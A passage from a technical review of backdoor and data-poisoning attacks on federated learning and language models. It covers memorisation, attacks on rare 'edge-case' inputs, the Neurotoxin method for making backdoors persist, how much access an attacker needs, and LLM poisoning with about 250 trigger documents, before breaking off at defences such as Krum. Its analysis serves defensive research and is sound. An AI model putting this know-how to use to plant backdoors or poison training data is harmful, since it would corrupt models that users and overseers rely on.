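Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected how the model classified one test image of the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation value of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

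| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100 they then removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2 per cent of the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, and accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent. The drop on those 888 images accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the removed images had mattered almost only for the few test images that resembled them.

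Some of these pairs are artefacts. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had a smaller influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

These experiments are good evidence that one correctly labelled example can decide a prediction. They are weaker evidence about poisoning, because Feldman and Zhang removed examples and never changed a label. A correct label usually agrees with what the model has learned from the rest of its class, while an attacker's label has to overcome it. An attacker may therefore need more examples than an honest user to have the same effect.

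Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 examples then had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers, which placed the odd examples close to the others with the same label. Those layers would presumably place a plane mislabelled as a truck near the trucks in the same way.

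Some evidence also suggests that preventing memorisation reduces accuracy. Differentially private training strictly limits the effect of any one example on the model, so the model cannot memorise individual labels. Feldman cites results in which this reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on MNIST, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Models trained this way fail mostly on outliers or atypical members of a class.

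Later work has mostly extended the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tests it on language tasks, using a method that estimates an example's influence without retraining the model. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle combinations of them, in which case preventing memorisation would reduce accuracy even more. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes another proof that accurate learning requires memorising single examples, but says it is unclear how far such proofs apply to typical datasets. It also warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. Engineers tune training methods on benchmarks with few wrong labels, where learning from a single example helps accuracy, so the same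 settings may be a poor choice when attackers contribute examples.

### Ordinary and rare targets under the same attack

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, compared rare and ordinary targets directly, by attacking both in the same federated systems. They call a target prototypical if it belongs to a common subpopulation, and a tail target if honest clients rarely hold anything like it. Each dataset had one target of each kind:

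| Dataset and network | Clients in total (per round) | Prototypical target | Tail target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated-MNIST digits, LeNet5 | 3,383 (30) | Sevens by 30 of the dataset's writers, labelled "1" (310 images) | Swedish ARDIS sevens, labelled "1" (660 images) |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-20 | 100 (40) | Green cars, labelled "bird" (30 images) | Southwest planes, labelled "truck" (784 images) |

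The attacks began on partly trained models that were 88 per cent accurate on the digits and 80 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The main defence limited the length of each client's update, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Honest clients shrink any update that exceeds the limit, which is called norm clipping, and the server rejects updates that are still too long. This makes model replacement difficult, because an attacker can no longer multiply its update by 30 or 100 to outweigh the other clients.

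Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. A minority of attackers cannot raise the median at will, and the median falls as honest updates get shorter during training. A limit equal to the median would have constrained half the clients and slowed training, but 1.5 times the median caused no noticeable delay. The limits ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10.

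The first test used a single-shot attacker, who controls one client in one round. Without the limit, one scaled-up update installed either kind of backdoor. Honest training almost completely removed the prototypical backdoor within a few rounds, but the backdoor on Swedish sevens lasted at least 200 rounds. With the limit, the attack failed on both kinds of target.

A continuous attacker, who controls one client in every round, did much better. That client was one of 30 participants for the digits and one of 40 for CIFAR-10. Under the same limit, the attack on tail targets reached a 50 per cent success rate after about 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10, while the rate on prototypical targets stayed below 10 per cent throughout training. Lycklama and colleagues consider such access unlikely in practice, but the comparison still shows how much the choice of target matters.

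The honest clients' data explains the difference well. An update that teaches the model to read ordinary sevens as ones competes with 29 honest updates, many of them from clients with correctly labelled sevens. Hardly anything in the honest updates counteracts an update about Southwest planes, so the attacker's changes can add up over many rounds even though the limit restricts how far each one moves the model.

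The attacker did not need to manipulate the weights either, since data poisoning came within 50 per cent of the success rate of model poisoning on tail targets. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that these attacks exploit the learning algorithm rather than the rule for combining updates. They argue that a limit strict enough to stop the attacks would also keep the model from learning less representative honest data.

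The comparison has some weaknesses. Green cars are an odd choice of prototypical target, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had chosen them as an unusual feature. The attacker also had far fewer images of green cars than of Southwest planes, and the two attacks used different wrong labels. For the ordinary sevens, the researchers apparently measured success on the same backdoor images the attacker used. If anything, this should have raised the success rate, so it doesn't explain why the rate was so low.

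Two further experiments are less affected by these problems. In one, the targets were images of random noise. The model memorised them perfectly after a single-shot attack without a limit, and kept the attacker's label for many rounds. A continuous attacker got the model to memorise them almost perfectly in under 100 rounds despite the limit. Here ordinary data poisoning worked about as well as model poisoning. Noise has no correct class, so this experiment is better evidence of how readily a network learns a label that nobody contradicts than of how readily it gives up a correct answer.

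In the other experiment, Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to the prototypical targets. The attack's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and by more than 25 for CIFAR-10. The objects were unchanged, but the honest data did not cover images with the pattern, so this is the most direct evidence in the study that coverage determines whether the attack succeeds. Part of the increase may instead have occurred because a pattern that is identical in every image is easy for a network to learn.

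The attack also worked on prototypical inputs when the attacker controlled enough clients. The success rate exceeded 50 per cent on ordinary sevens with 8 malicious clients out of 30 in each round, and on green cars with 20 out of 40. With only one or two malicious clients in a round, the rate stayed low on both. Wrong labels thus seem to compete with correct ones on common inputs as well as rare ones. An attacker needs many clients to outnumber the honest examples of an ordinary seven, but one client may be enough to supply nearly every example of a Swedish seven.

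### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues support the same view with an argument about the network's weights. In Theorem 1, they state that if small changes to the target inputs can make a network misclassify them, then under certain conditions a change to the weights can cause the same errors without altering ordinary predictions. Ordinary networks are well known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the theorem implies that backdoors would be hard to avoid.

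The proof concerns a fully connected network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that cannot lengthen any vector. Let W be the matrix of one layer, and let a_j be the vector that reaches that layer when the network receives input x_j. Each target input has an adversarial version, less than ε away, that the network already gives the attacker's label. Let b_j be the vector that reaches the same layer when the network receives this version.

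The attacker replaces W with a new matrix W′ that meets two constraints:

$$W'a_j = Wa_j \ \text{ for ordinary inputs}, \qquad W'a_j = Wb_j \ \text{ for target inputs}$$

The first constraint keeps the layer's output the same for every ordinary input, so the later layers' predictions don't change. The second constraint makes an unaltered target input produce the output that its adversarial version used to produce, so the later layers give it the attacker's label.

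Now write Δ = W′ − W for the change in the weights and e_j = b_j − a_j for the effect of the adversarial change at this layer. The constraints become Δa_j = 0 for ordinary inputs and Δa_j = We_j for target inputs. Stack the vectors a_j as the rows of a matrix X, and let E be the matrix whose columns are e_j for target inputs and zero for ordinary ones. Both constraints then fit into one equation, and if XXᵀ is invertible, the solution with the smallest norm is

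$$\Delta X^{\top} = WE, \qquad \Delta = WE\,(XX^{\top})^{-1}X$$

Multiplying the second expression by Xᵀ gives back the first, which confirms that it is a solution.

The upper bound on the size of Δ comes from bounding each factor. The norm of W is at most one. The earlier layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so each e_j is no longer than ε, and with m target inputs the norm of E is at most ε√m. The norm of the remaining factor is 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest singular value of X, a number close to zero when the rows of X are nearly linearly dependent. Together these give

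$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

For the 784 Southwest training images, √m is 28.

For the lower bound, take a target input j and an ordinary input i and subtract one constraint from the other. The result is Δ(a_j − a_i) = We_j, and therefore

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \max_{i,j}\frac{\lVert We_j\rVert}{\lVert a_j-a_i\rVert}$$

(The theorem as printed applies W to the whole vector b_j in the numerator, but the proof gives the difference e_j.) If a target input and an ordinary input have nearly the same representation inside the network, the denominator is small and the weights may have to change a lot. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to choose edge cases. The upper bound does not depend on rarity, so it would apply equally to common inputs.

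The theorem's weak point is its assumption that XXᵀ is invertible. X has one row for each input, ordinary or targeted, and one column for each number that enters the layer. The rank of XXᵀ cannot exceed the number of columns, so XXᵀ can be invertible only if the layer takes at least as many numbers as there are inputs. In the VGG-9 network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the final layer takes 512 numbers, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The earlier layers are convolutional, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but even if every position in the image counts separately, the widest input to any of them has 16,384 numbers.

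A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' conference paper doubted the assumption because the activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated and low-rank, which would leave the upper bound "vacuous". The construction also fails if the vectors from the 50,000 ordinary images span all 512 dimensions. The only Δ that satisfies the first constraint is then zero, which cannot change the label of any target input.

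Networks that don't meet the conditions of Theorem 1 can still be vulnerable. A real attacker only has to keep each ordinary output on the same side of the boundary between classes, and most ordinary images have a wide enough margin to allow some movement. The experiments show that attackers can find suitable weights for such networks, but this evidence is independent of the theorem. The claim that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples is therefore proved only for unusually wide networks. Even for those, the theorem establishes only that harmful weights exist, and an attacker would still have to get the server to adopt them.

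### Two results on detecting backdoors

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to detect. In Proposition 1, the defender has a trained network f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input. The defender must decide whether f and g differ anywhere on the cube [0,1]ⁿ, where each of the n input numbers lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard but note that the result may already be known.

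The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT problem consists of a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. For each variable x_k, the network computes ReLU(2x_k − 1), which is 1 when x_k is 1, and ReLU(1 − 2x_k), which is 1 when x_k is 0. These stand for "true" and "false". It then adds up the three numbers that belong to each clause and caps the sum at 1, which gives c_i for clause i. With m clauses, the output is

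$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i - m + 1\right)$$

and g is zero everywhere. A choice that satisfies every clause makes f equal to 1. Conversely, if f is positive at some point, moving each x_k to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers it, and the corner reached in this way satisfies every clause. A fast method for comparing any two such functions would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

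The result concerns the worst case, and the networks in its proof are built from logical formulas rather than trained. It therefore does not establish whether a particular network trained on photographs is hard to check. It also counts any difference between f and g as a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes. Practical detectors have an easier task because they can look for signs of tampering and tolerate some errors. They also lack g, which classifies every input correctly; a defender who had it could use it in place of f.

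Proposition 2 is closer to edge cases. Wang and colleagues want two functions that agree almost everywhere, so that a search guided by gradients gets no hint of where they differ. They assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over [0,1]ⁿ and use the average of the coordinates, x̄:

$$f(x) = \max(\bar{x} - 1,\, 0), \qquad g(x) = \max\left(\bar{x} - \tfrac{1}{2},\, 0\right)$$

The function f is zero on the whole cube, and g is positive only where the average of the coordinates exceeds one half. The proof in the preprint's appendix wrongly cites Hoeffding's inequality to show that the coordinates add up to at least n/2 with probability at most e^(−n/2). The probability is exactly one half, because replacing every x_i with 1 − x_i swaps the two sides of the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average strays from its expected value, but here the threshold is the expected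 value, since each coordinate averages one half. A defender could therefore find the difference between f and g by trying a few random inputs.

The conference version by Wang and colleagues replaces "exponentially low measure" with "vanishingly small measure" in the statement and leaves the proof to a supplement. A higher threshold repairs the argument. Let g(x) = max(x̄ − 3/4, 0), which is positive only if the coordinates add up to more than 3n/4. For an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the expected value by t or more at exp(−2nt²). With t = 1/4, this gives

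$$P\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \ge \tfrac{3n}{4}\right) \le e^{-n/8}$$

A digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, which would make the bound e^(−98), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The two functions differ at the corner where every coordinate is 1, because f is zero there and g is 1/4. Outside the small region, both functions and their gradients are zero, so a gradient search from a random starting point would almost certainly fail to find an input where they differ.

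Even the repaired result applies to a narrow kind of detector. It assumes that inputs are uniform noise, which photographs don't resemble, and one reviewer asked how strong that assumption was. A defender who suspected a problem with unusual planes could start from photographs of planes, well inside the region that matters. In the constructed example, a defender could also start from an all-white image or read the threshold from the network's weights. The proposition supports the modest point that random testing can miss a backdoor on rare inputs.

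### Model size and room to memorise

If edge-case attacks depend on memorisation, a smaller network should be harder to attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using VGG-9 networks with convolutional layers at half, full and double their normal width. On the Sentiment140 tweets, they set the size of the LSTM's word representations and internal state to 25, 50, 100 or 200. A data-poisoning attacker took part once every ten training rounds. The attack worked more easily on larger models in both tasks, and it was easy on LSTMs of size 100 and above. The smaller models were also less accurate on the main task.

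This trend fits the memorisation argument, but it's not a strong test of it. A small network learns many things less well, including the attacker's task, so its greater resistance need not come from a lack of capacity to memorise odd examples. Even with its layers halved in width, the narrow VGG-9 has about 2.3 million weights, or some 46 for every training image, so it was not really short of capacity.

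*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a more precise measure of spare capacity than the number of weights. Its "memorization capacity" is the number of additional sets of inputs, irrelevant to the normal data distribution, that a type of model can memorise while still classifying normal data correctly. For backdoors with a trigger patch, a successful poisoning attack exists if and only if the capacity on the patched images is nonzero. The measure depends on the data as well as the model, so a small network could still have spare capacity on inputs that never occur in ordinary use.

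The loss of main-task accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment may also understate the harm of using a smaller network. Feldman argues that limiting memorisation disproportionately harms rare subpopulations, which contribute little to average test accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not report how well the smaller models classified correctly labelled rare inputs.

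## The case that the attack needs more access than real attackers have

An attacker who wants to poison a phone keyboard's word predictor has to control some phones, wait until the server picks them, and hope that updates from other phones don't undo the damage. Critics accept that poisoning works in simulations, but they object that the simulations give the attacker too many clients and too many turns in training, and usually leave the rare inputs out of everyone else's data.

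Google researchers co-wrote two of the main papers arguing this view. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on a digit classifier while honest clients kept correctly labelled examples of the target. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many clients an attacker could plausibly control in a working system. Google trains its Gboard keyboard with federated learning, so its researchers know how such systems run, but they also have a reason to want people to trust those systems.

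### How often an attacker gets a turn

If the server picks n of K clients at random in each round, any one client takes part every K/n rounds on average. In the CIFAR-10 task of Wang and colleagues, that is once every 20 rounds. In many of their tests, however, the attacker took part on a fixed schedule of once every ten rounds, twice as often as a single client would. Sun and colleagues give a formula that converts such a schedule into a number of attackers. Someone who controls a share ε of the clients has εn of them in an average round, and so gets a turn about every

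$$f = \frac{1}{\varepsilon n}$$

rounds. Setting f to 10 gives the number of compromised clients that each experiment implies. The last two rows use the figures that Sun and colleagues consider more realistic for phones.

| Task | Clients in total (per round) | Average wait for one client | Attackers needed for a turn every ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (10) | 20 rounds | 2 (1%) |
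| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 113 rounds | 11 (0.33%) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (10) | 100 rounds | 10 (1%) |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | 195 rounds | 19 (1%) |
| Reddit, as in the main text | 80,000 (100) | 800 rounds | 80 (0.1%) |
| Reddit, as in the appendix | 80,000 (10) | 8,000 rounds | 800 (1%) |
| Phones, large rounds | 10 million (1,000) | 10,000 rounds | 1,000 (0.01%) |
| Phones, small rounds | 10 million (100) | 100,000 rounds | 10,000 (0.1%) |

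The percentages are easier to compare than the waiting times, because a single update has less influence in a round with more clients. An attacker with 1 per cent of the clients supplies about 1 per cent of all updates, however many the server collects per round.

A fixed schedule also guarantees that the attacker gets turns, whereas a randomly selected client that takes part every 20 rounds on average has about a 5 per cent chance of getting none in 60 rounds. Sun and colleagues compared the two with the same average number of attacks and found the fixed schedule only slightly more effective. The objection is therefore mostly about how many turns the attacker gets, rather than how regular they are.

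Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who take part less often. In some runs they fixed the schedule, from an attack in every round to one in every hundred. In others the server picked clients at random from a population in which attackers made up between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Fewer attackers or fewer turns slowed the attack, but even at very low frequencies the backdoor gradually took hold if training went on long enough. With ten clients per round, as for CIFAR-10, one attack in every hundred rounds amounts to 0.1 per cent of the updates, which is a fifth of the share a single member of a 200-client population would contribute on average. Limiting an attacker's turns doesn't seem to be enough to stop an edge-case attack when nobody else holds the inputs.

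Another laboratory's results are less favourable to the attacker. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10 per cent of the clients for 300 rounds, with clients selected at random for each round and a model that had already converged at the start. This is far more access than the critics think likely. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round, an average round included one attacker, and the edge-case attack succeeded only 46.6 per cent of the time over the last 30 rounds. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, there were about three attackers among the 30 clients in each round, and the attack succeeded 91.6 per cent of the time. Dao and colleagues used a different network from Wang and colleagues and gave every client equal weight, and either change could explain the weak CIFAR-10 result.

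Many papers do not report enough to establish how much access their attackers had. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers that test a well-known attack in which several clients each plant part of a trigger. Eight of the papers do not state whether the malicious clients had to wait to be selected or took part automatically. In Lian and colleagues' own experiments, which used patch triggers, the number of malicious updates that reached the server explained most of the attack's strength. A single attacker who submitted scaled-up updates in four rounds came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers who submitted one each.

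### How many clients a real attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker realistic in systems with thousands to billions of devices. A data poisoner changes the examples on some devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. They put the limit for this attacker at about 0.1 per cent of clients. A model poisoner breaks into the devices, reads the current model whenever the server picks one of them, and writes a new malicious update each time. This takes much deeper access, so they set the limit at about 0.01 per cent. Earlier research on attacks and defences had assumed that attackers could control 25 or even 50 per cent of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

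These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts in federated learning, not from counts of compromised phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues support them with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their operating systems, rent an existing network of hacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and abuse checks, and might need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the real app changed.

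The cost of the phones is a weaker objection than the attacker's motive. At $25 each, 0.01 per cent of ten million phones would cost $25,000, and 0.01 per cent of a billion would cost $2.5 million. But engineers who controlled that many phones could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud than by getting a photograph misclassified. An insider at the app's maker who could reach 10 per cent of the phones could probably also reach the server, and would then have no need to poison the model through the phones. The prospect of more profitable crimes, however, only deters attackers who want money. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that installs altered firmware on its employees' phones so that a keyboard will complete a competitor's name with an accusation of theft. That attacker wants a particular output from the model and already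 owns the phones.

By these limits, the standard schedule for CIFAR-10 gives a data poisoner ten times too many clients and a model poisoner a hundred times too many. The Reddit schedule with 100 clients per round is just within the limit for data poisoning. In the word-prediction attacks of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the 8 model poisoners among 80,000 participants were 0.01 per cent, exactly the limit. Data poisoning needed 400 participants for the same result, which is 0.5 per cent and five times the limit. So the limits would permit the stronger attack, model poisoning, and rule out data poisoning, at least on a server with no defence.

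Shejwalkar and colleagues then attacked systems at these limits. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and model poisoning by 0.01 per cent of clients lowered it to 82.9. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 85.3 per cent, and model poisoning lowered it to 76.4. The paper's figures for FEMNIST are inconsistent, with losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in the results section. The server in these tests simply averaged the clients' updates, and the researchers attribute its resilience to random selection, since most rounds contained no malicious client.

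Those attacks were untargeted, meaning they tried to lower accuracy on every input. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose them deliberately and limit their conclusions to them. The results are weak evidence about edge cases, because the explanation for them is that honest clients repair the damage in rounds without an attacker by retraining the model on ordinary inputs. If none of those clients has a photograph of a Southwest plane, they have no data to correct its label. The experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which an edge-case attack would leave almost unchanged.

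The waiting-time argument also does not apply to federated learning among hospitals or banks, because there may be fewer than a hundred clients and all of them take part in every round. One malicious hospital among a hundred would supply 1 per cent of the updates, the same share as the attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting, because the participants sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and would risk prosecution.

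Sun and colleagues tested a targeted attack meant to make a model read the sevens of 30 chosen writers as ones. The model was trained across 3,383 clients, each holding about 100 digits written by one person. The attack worked much better when the attacker took part in every round, which would require about 113 compromised clients, than when it took part in every tenth round, which would require 11. Success declined as the attacker's share fell below 1 per cent. The attack also became harder as the number of chosen writers rose from 10 to 50. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a network of fixed size has more trouble fitting many exceptions, and because honest clients hold more correctly labelled sevens that resemble the targets. These were ordinary sevens, though, and *RoFL* later found that a similar target resisted an attacker who took part in every round and succeeded with rare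 targets.

### Who else holds the rare inputs

The attacker's share of the clients matters mainly relative to how many honest clients hold the same kind of input. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the rare examples they gave to honest clients with correct labels. The attacker held all of the examples in the first version, half in the second and a tenth in the third.

If all the data were in one place and the model could not tell the rare inputs apart, it would learn to give the wrong label a probability equal to that label's share of the examples, which is m/(m + h) for m wrong labels and h right ones. That probability would be 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in the three versions of the experiment, so the attack should succeed in the first, tie in the second and fail in the third. But the attack was still fairly strong in the second version.

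Federated averaging departs from this arithmetic, partly because clients take many training steps before they send their updates. If each client took a single gradient step and the server weighted clients by how much data they had, the average would be the same as one step on the pooled data. Over many steps, a client with 400 mislabelled planes can fit them almost completely, and another 400 would hardly change its update. The number of clients that hold each label can therefore matter more than the number of examples, which favours honest users if the rare input is spread thinly across many of them.

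The server's choice of clients also matters, because a correct label affects a round only if the server picks a client that holds it. After several consecutive rounds with an attacker and no honest client holding the correct label, the model will favor the wrong label, regardless of how many clients in the whole population hold each one. An attacker who takes part on a fixed schedule can rely on such runs occurring.

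The Reddit version of the experiment shows how large this effect can be. The attacker's data contained the negative sentence about Athens 100 times. For the condition in which honest clients hold half of the examples, the researchers spread 40,000 copies of a positive version among the 80,000 clients. The server picked ten clients per round, and the attacker took part in every tenth round. Over ten rounds, the 99 honest updates would contain about 50 positive sentences, against the attacker's 100 negative ones (assuming that the attacker kept all 100). In the 90 per cent condition, with 72,000 positive sentences, the honest updates would contain about 89. The negative version thus made up about 67 per cent of the sentences that reached training in the first condition and 53 per cent in the second, rather than 50 and 10 per cent.

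If the server picked clients at random, a single attacker would wait 8,000 rounds on average to be selected. Honest clients would contribute about 40,000 positive sentences in that time, even in the half-and-half condition. The critics are right that this test does not show an attack surviving a realistic number of honest examples, because the attacker's schedule offsets most of the effect of those examples.

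The comparison also suggests roughly which inputs a realistic attacker could target. If all clients have equal weight and the server picks them at random, an attacker with 0.1 per cent of the clients outnumbers the honest clients that hold an input only if fewer than one client in a thousand has it. For an attacker with 0.01 per cent, the threshold is one in ten thousand. A photo app with many American users might well have more than one Southwest passenger per thousand, in which case the attack from the CIFAR-10 experiments would probably fail. Handwriting like that in old Swedish church records is a better candidate. A model poisoner can do somewhat better than this rule implies because it can strengthen its updates. So can an attacker whose target is on many phones but unlabelled, which is more likely with photographs, because someone has to label them, than with a keyboard, where the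 next word typed is the label.

Limited access therefore leaves an attacker with fewer possible targets, but still some. If one person in 100,000 has a particular input, it would be on about 100 of ten million phones, a tenth of the 1,000 phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues would allow a model poisoner. An attack on that input would affect few people.

### How long a backdoor lasts

An attacker who gets few turns also needs the backdoor to survive between turns and after the last one. Zhang and colleagues use a single weight to explain why it usually fades. The attacker raises the weight to plant the backdoor. If honest clients use the same weight for ordinary inputs, their training will eventually move it back, and the chance that this has happened grows with every round.

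The Neurotoxin attack tries to avoid those weights. The malicious client finds the few per cent of weights that changed most in the shared model's previous round and leaves them alone. It trains the backdoor into the others, which honest clients are less likely to change. The proportion left alone has to stay small. In one test, leaving out 15 per cent of the weights gave a shorter-lived backdoor than the ordinary attack, because too little of the network remained for training the backdoor.

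Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before its success rate drops below 50 per cent. They attacked a word predictor trained on Reddit posts with three sets of phrases, and regarded the phrases about roads as rare and the other two sets as common. The attacker controlled one of the ten clients in each of 40 or 80 consecutive rounds. Lifespans are in rounds:

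| Phrases that activate the backdoor | Ordinary attack, 40 rounds | Neurotoxin, 40 rounds | Ordinary attack, 80 rounds | Neurotoxin, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People in [place] are" (common) | 11 | 67 | 44 | 197 |
| "[Skin colour] people are" (common) | 17 | 70 | 78 | 123 |
| "Roads in [place] are" (rare) | 18 | 54 | 124 | 235 |

After 40 rounds of attack, the rarity of the trigger phrases made hardly any difference to how long the ordinary backdoor lasted. After 80 rounds of attack, the backdoor lasted 124 rounds with the rare phrases about roads, against 44 and 78 with the common ones. The road phrases also name particular places, including Athens, so the distinction between rare and common is not very clear here.

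All of these attackers had a great deal of access while the attack lasted. Zhang and colleagues point out that 40 malicious updates are only about 0.2 per cent of the 22,000 in the training run. But to have one client in every ten-client round by chance, an attacker would need to control 800 of the 8,000 clients. The limit of 0.01 per cent for model poisoning would allow about one client, which would get a turn every 800 rounds. Every backdoor in the table fell below 50 per cent long before that, and a single turn would presumably plant a weaker one. This supports the critics, although a short-lived backdoor is enough if the company happens to release the model soon after the attack.

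Backdoors on rare images lasted much longer. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with Swedish sevens, the Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50 per cent for thousands of rounds, too long for them to measure its lifespan. The Southwest backdoor on CIFAR-100 also faded too slowly to measure, which they attributed to each client having almost no related data. Backdoors on ordinary images also lasted longer when honest clients had fewer examples. A backdoor that made the model confuse two whole classes lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many images. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the longer lifespan on CIFAR-100 is what one would expect if honest clients' examples help erase a backdoor.

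Dao and colleagues had mixed results when they compared rare inputs with a fixed patch trigger. On FEMNIST the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the patch 48, but on CIFAR-10 the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero and the patch 263 rounds. The zero is a little misleading because the edge-case attack never got above 50.5 per cent, so there was no strong backdoor to fade. They also found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. With different data, each client picks different weights to protect, and together they change more of the weights that honest clients use. An attacker using many compromised phones therefore also has to coordinate the data on them.

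### Absolute numbers and shares

Critics usually express an attacker's access as a share of the clients or the data, which makes attacks look harder as systems grow. Others reply that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. The best evidence for this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models trained on pooled text.

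The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

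The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion. The researchers also resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

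Zhang and colleagues' federated learning result supports the same conclusion. With ten clients per round and 80 malicious turns, the phrases about skin colour had a lifespan of 78 rounds under the ordinary attack and 123 under Neurotoxin. With 100 clients per round and 150 malicious turns, the lifespans were 56 and 154 rounds. Each malicious update had a tenth as much weight in the average, yet the attacker needed only about twice as many turns for a broadly similar result. This is one comparison on one task, but it suggests that adding honest clients with no relevant data dilutes an attack less than their number implies.

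The formula m/(m + h) gives a reason to expect this for a planted trigger. No clean document contains the trigger phrase, so h stays zero even when the collection of text is 20 times as large, and the added clean text contains nothing that contradicts the attacker's examples.

Natural rare inputs differ from triggers that an attacker invents because they also appear in honest text. Suppose that honest text mentions an obscure subject once in every 100 million tokens. The 12 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for a standard model with 600 million parameters would include about 120 mentions, and the 260 billion for their largest models about 2,600. An attacker would need over 20 times as many poisoned documents to outnumber the mentions in the larger dataset. The near-constant number of poisoned documents is therefore good evidence about invented triggers, and about natural inputs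 that are almost absent from even a very large dataset. The amount of poison needed for more common inputs should grow with the honest data.

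## The case that robust training can stop the attack

A server that cannot keep attackers out can still limit what their updates do to the shared model. Edge-case attacks first succeeded against servers that checked only an update's length or its distance from other updates. An attacker can pass both checks and still teach the model the wrong label. Defenders argue that newer training methods avoid this weakness by restricting which weights can change, looking for traces of a backdoor, or using outside knowledge about the inputs.

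### Rules based on length and distance

Let u_i be client i's update, the list of changes it proposes to the model's weights. Norm clipping, the main defence in *RoFL*, shrinks any update longer than a limit L:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{L}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right)$$

An update within the limit goes through unchanged.

Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. The server decides how many malicious updates, f, it wants to tolerate among the n it receives. It scores each update by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, the set N_i:

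$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2$$

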